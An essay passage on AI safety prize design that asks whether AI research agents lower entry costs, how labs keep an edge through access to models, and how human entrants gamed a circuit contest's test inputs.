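A government can combine grants and prizes fairly cheaply by offering a $1 million prize for good results from people whom the Alignment Project turned down. This would give those applicants another chance and show how often the project's reviewers had been wrong.

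### Do AI research agents make entry cheaper?

AI agents can now do part of a research team's work. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) compares agents that spend 24 hours searching for better neural network designs, testing their ideas on small trial evaluations. One of the systems, MIRA, chooses what to investigate and then gives each investigation to a fresh agent.

Suppose such agents let one postdoc do in six months what used to take five people a year, using $100,000 of compute and model access. The cost of entering a prize would fall from $400,000 to $130,000, and the purse needed to break even with a one-in-ten chance of winning would fall from $4 million to $1.3 million. At a lab, the cost of entering would fall from $6 million for a team to $600,000 for one researcher with the same agents. High pay would then be less of an obstacle, because entering would cost the lab side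 less than five times as much as the postdoc, down from 15 times.

Cheaper entry attracts more rivals, so the sponsor gets more attempts for its money, but the entrants don't keep the savings. A $20 million purse that supported 50 postdoc teams could now support about 150 postdocs working alone, each with less than a 1 percent chance of winning. More than three-quarters of each entrant's spending now goes on compute and models, so much of the money entrants spend competing for a safety prize may end up with the frontier labs that sell them.

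Labs also have the advantage if winning depends on running the most attempts with the best model. They use their own models at cost, while outsiders pay the list price, and their staff can use new models before anyone else. Resolution expects labs to keep some of their strongest models from general use for long periods, and thinks independent groups may need good security to get access. Resolution plans to spend heavily on model use, which a lone postdoc can't do.

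Outsiders who know what to try may still have an advantage on some problems. When Resolution launched, its founders thought that models could prove theorems and run experiments but were worse than the best human researchers at choosing which ones were worthwhile. As long as that is true, an experienced theorist with a small budget could beat a lab team that makes many badly chosen attempts. Newcomers benefit less, because agents can do the routine work that junior researchers once used to prove themselves. The theorist's advantage may not last, since Resolution hopes to improve models' judgment by collecting data on how experts choose.

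Attempts that take little effort also create work for the sponsor. Zanolini and Le describe a contest to improve a circuit in which the test inputs depended on a number that entrants could change without altering the circuit. Entrants searched for numbers that produced favorable test inputs, and 19 of the 400 accepted submissions contained no other change. Choosing the inputs after each submission would prevent this. A submission fee would discourage useless attempts, but a fee large enough to matter to a lab could exclude a student.

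A fairer version would give every outside entrant the same allowance of model credits, as the AI Cyber Challenge did for its finalists, and deduct the fee from it. The allowance would make up for some of the difference in money, but entrants would have the same models as the labs' own staff only if the labs gave them access.
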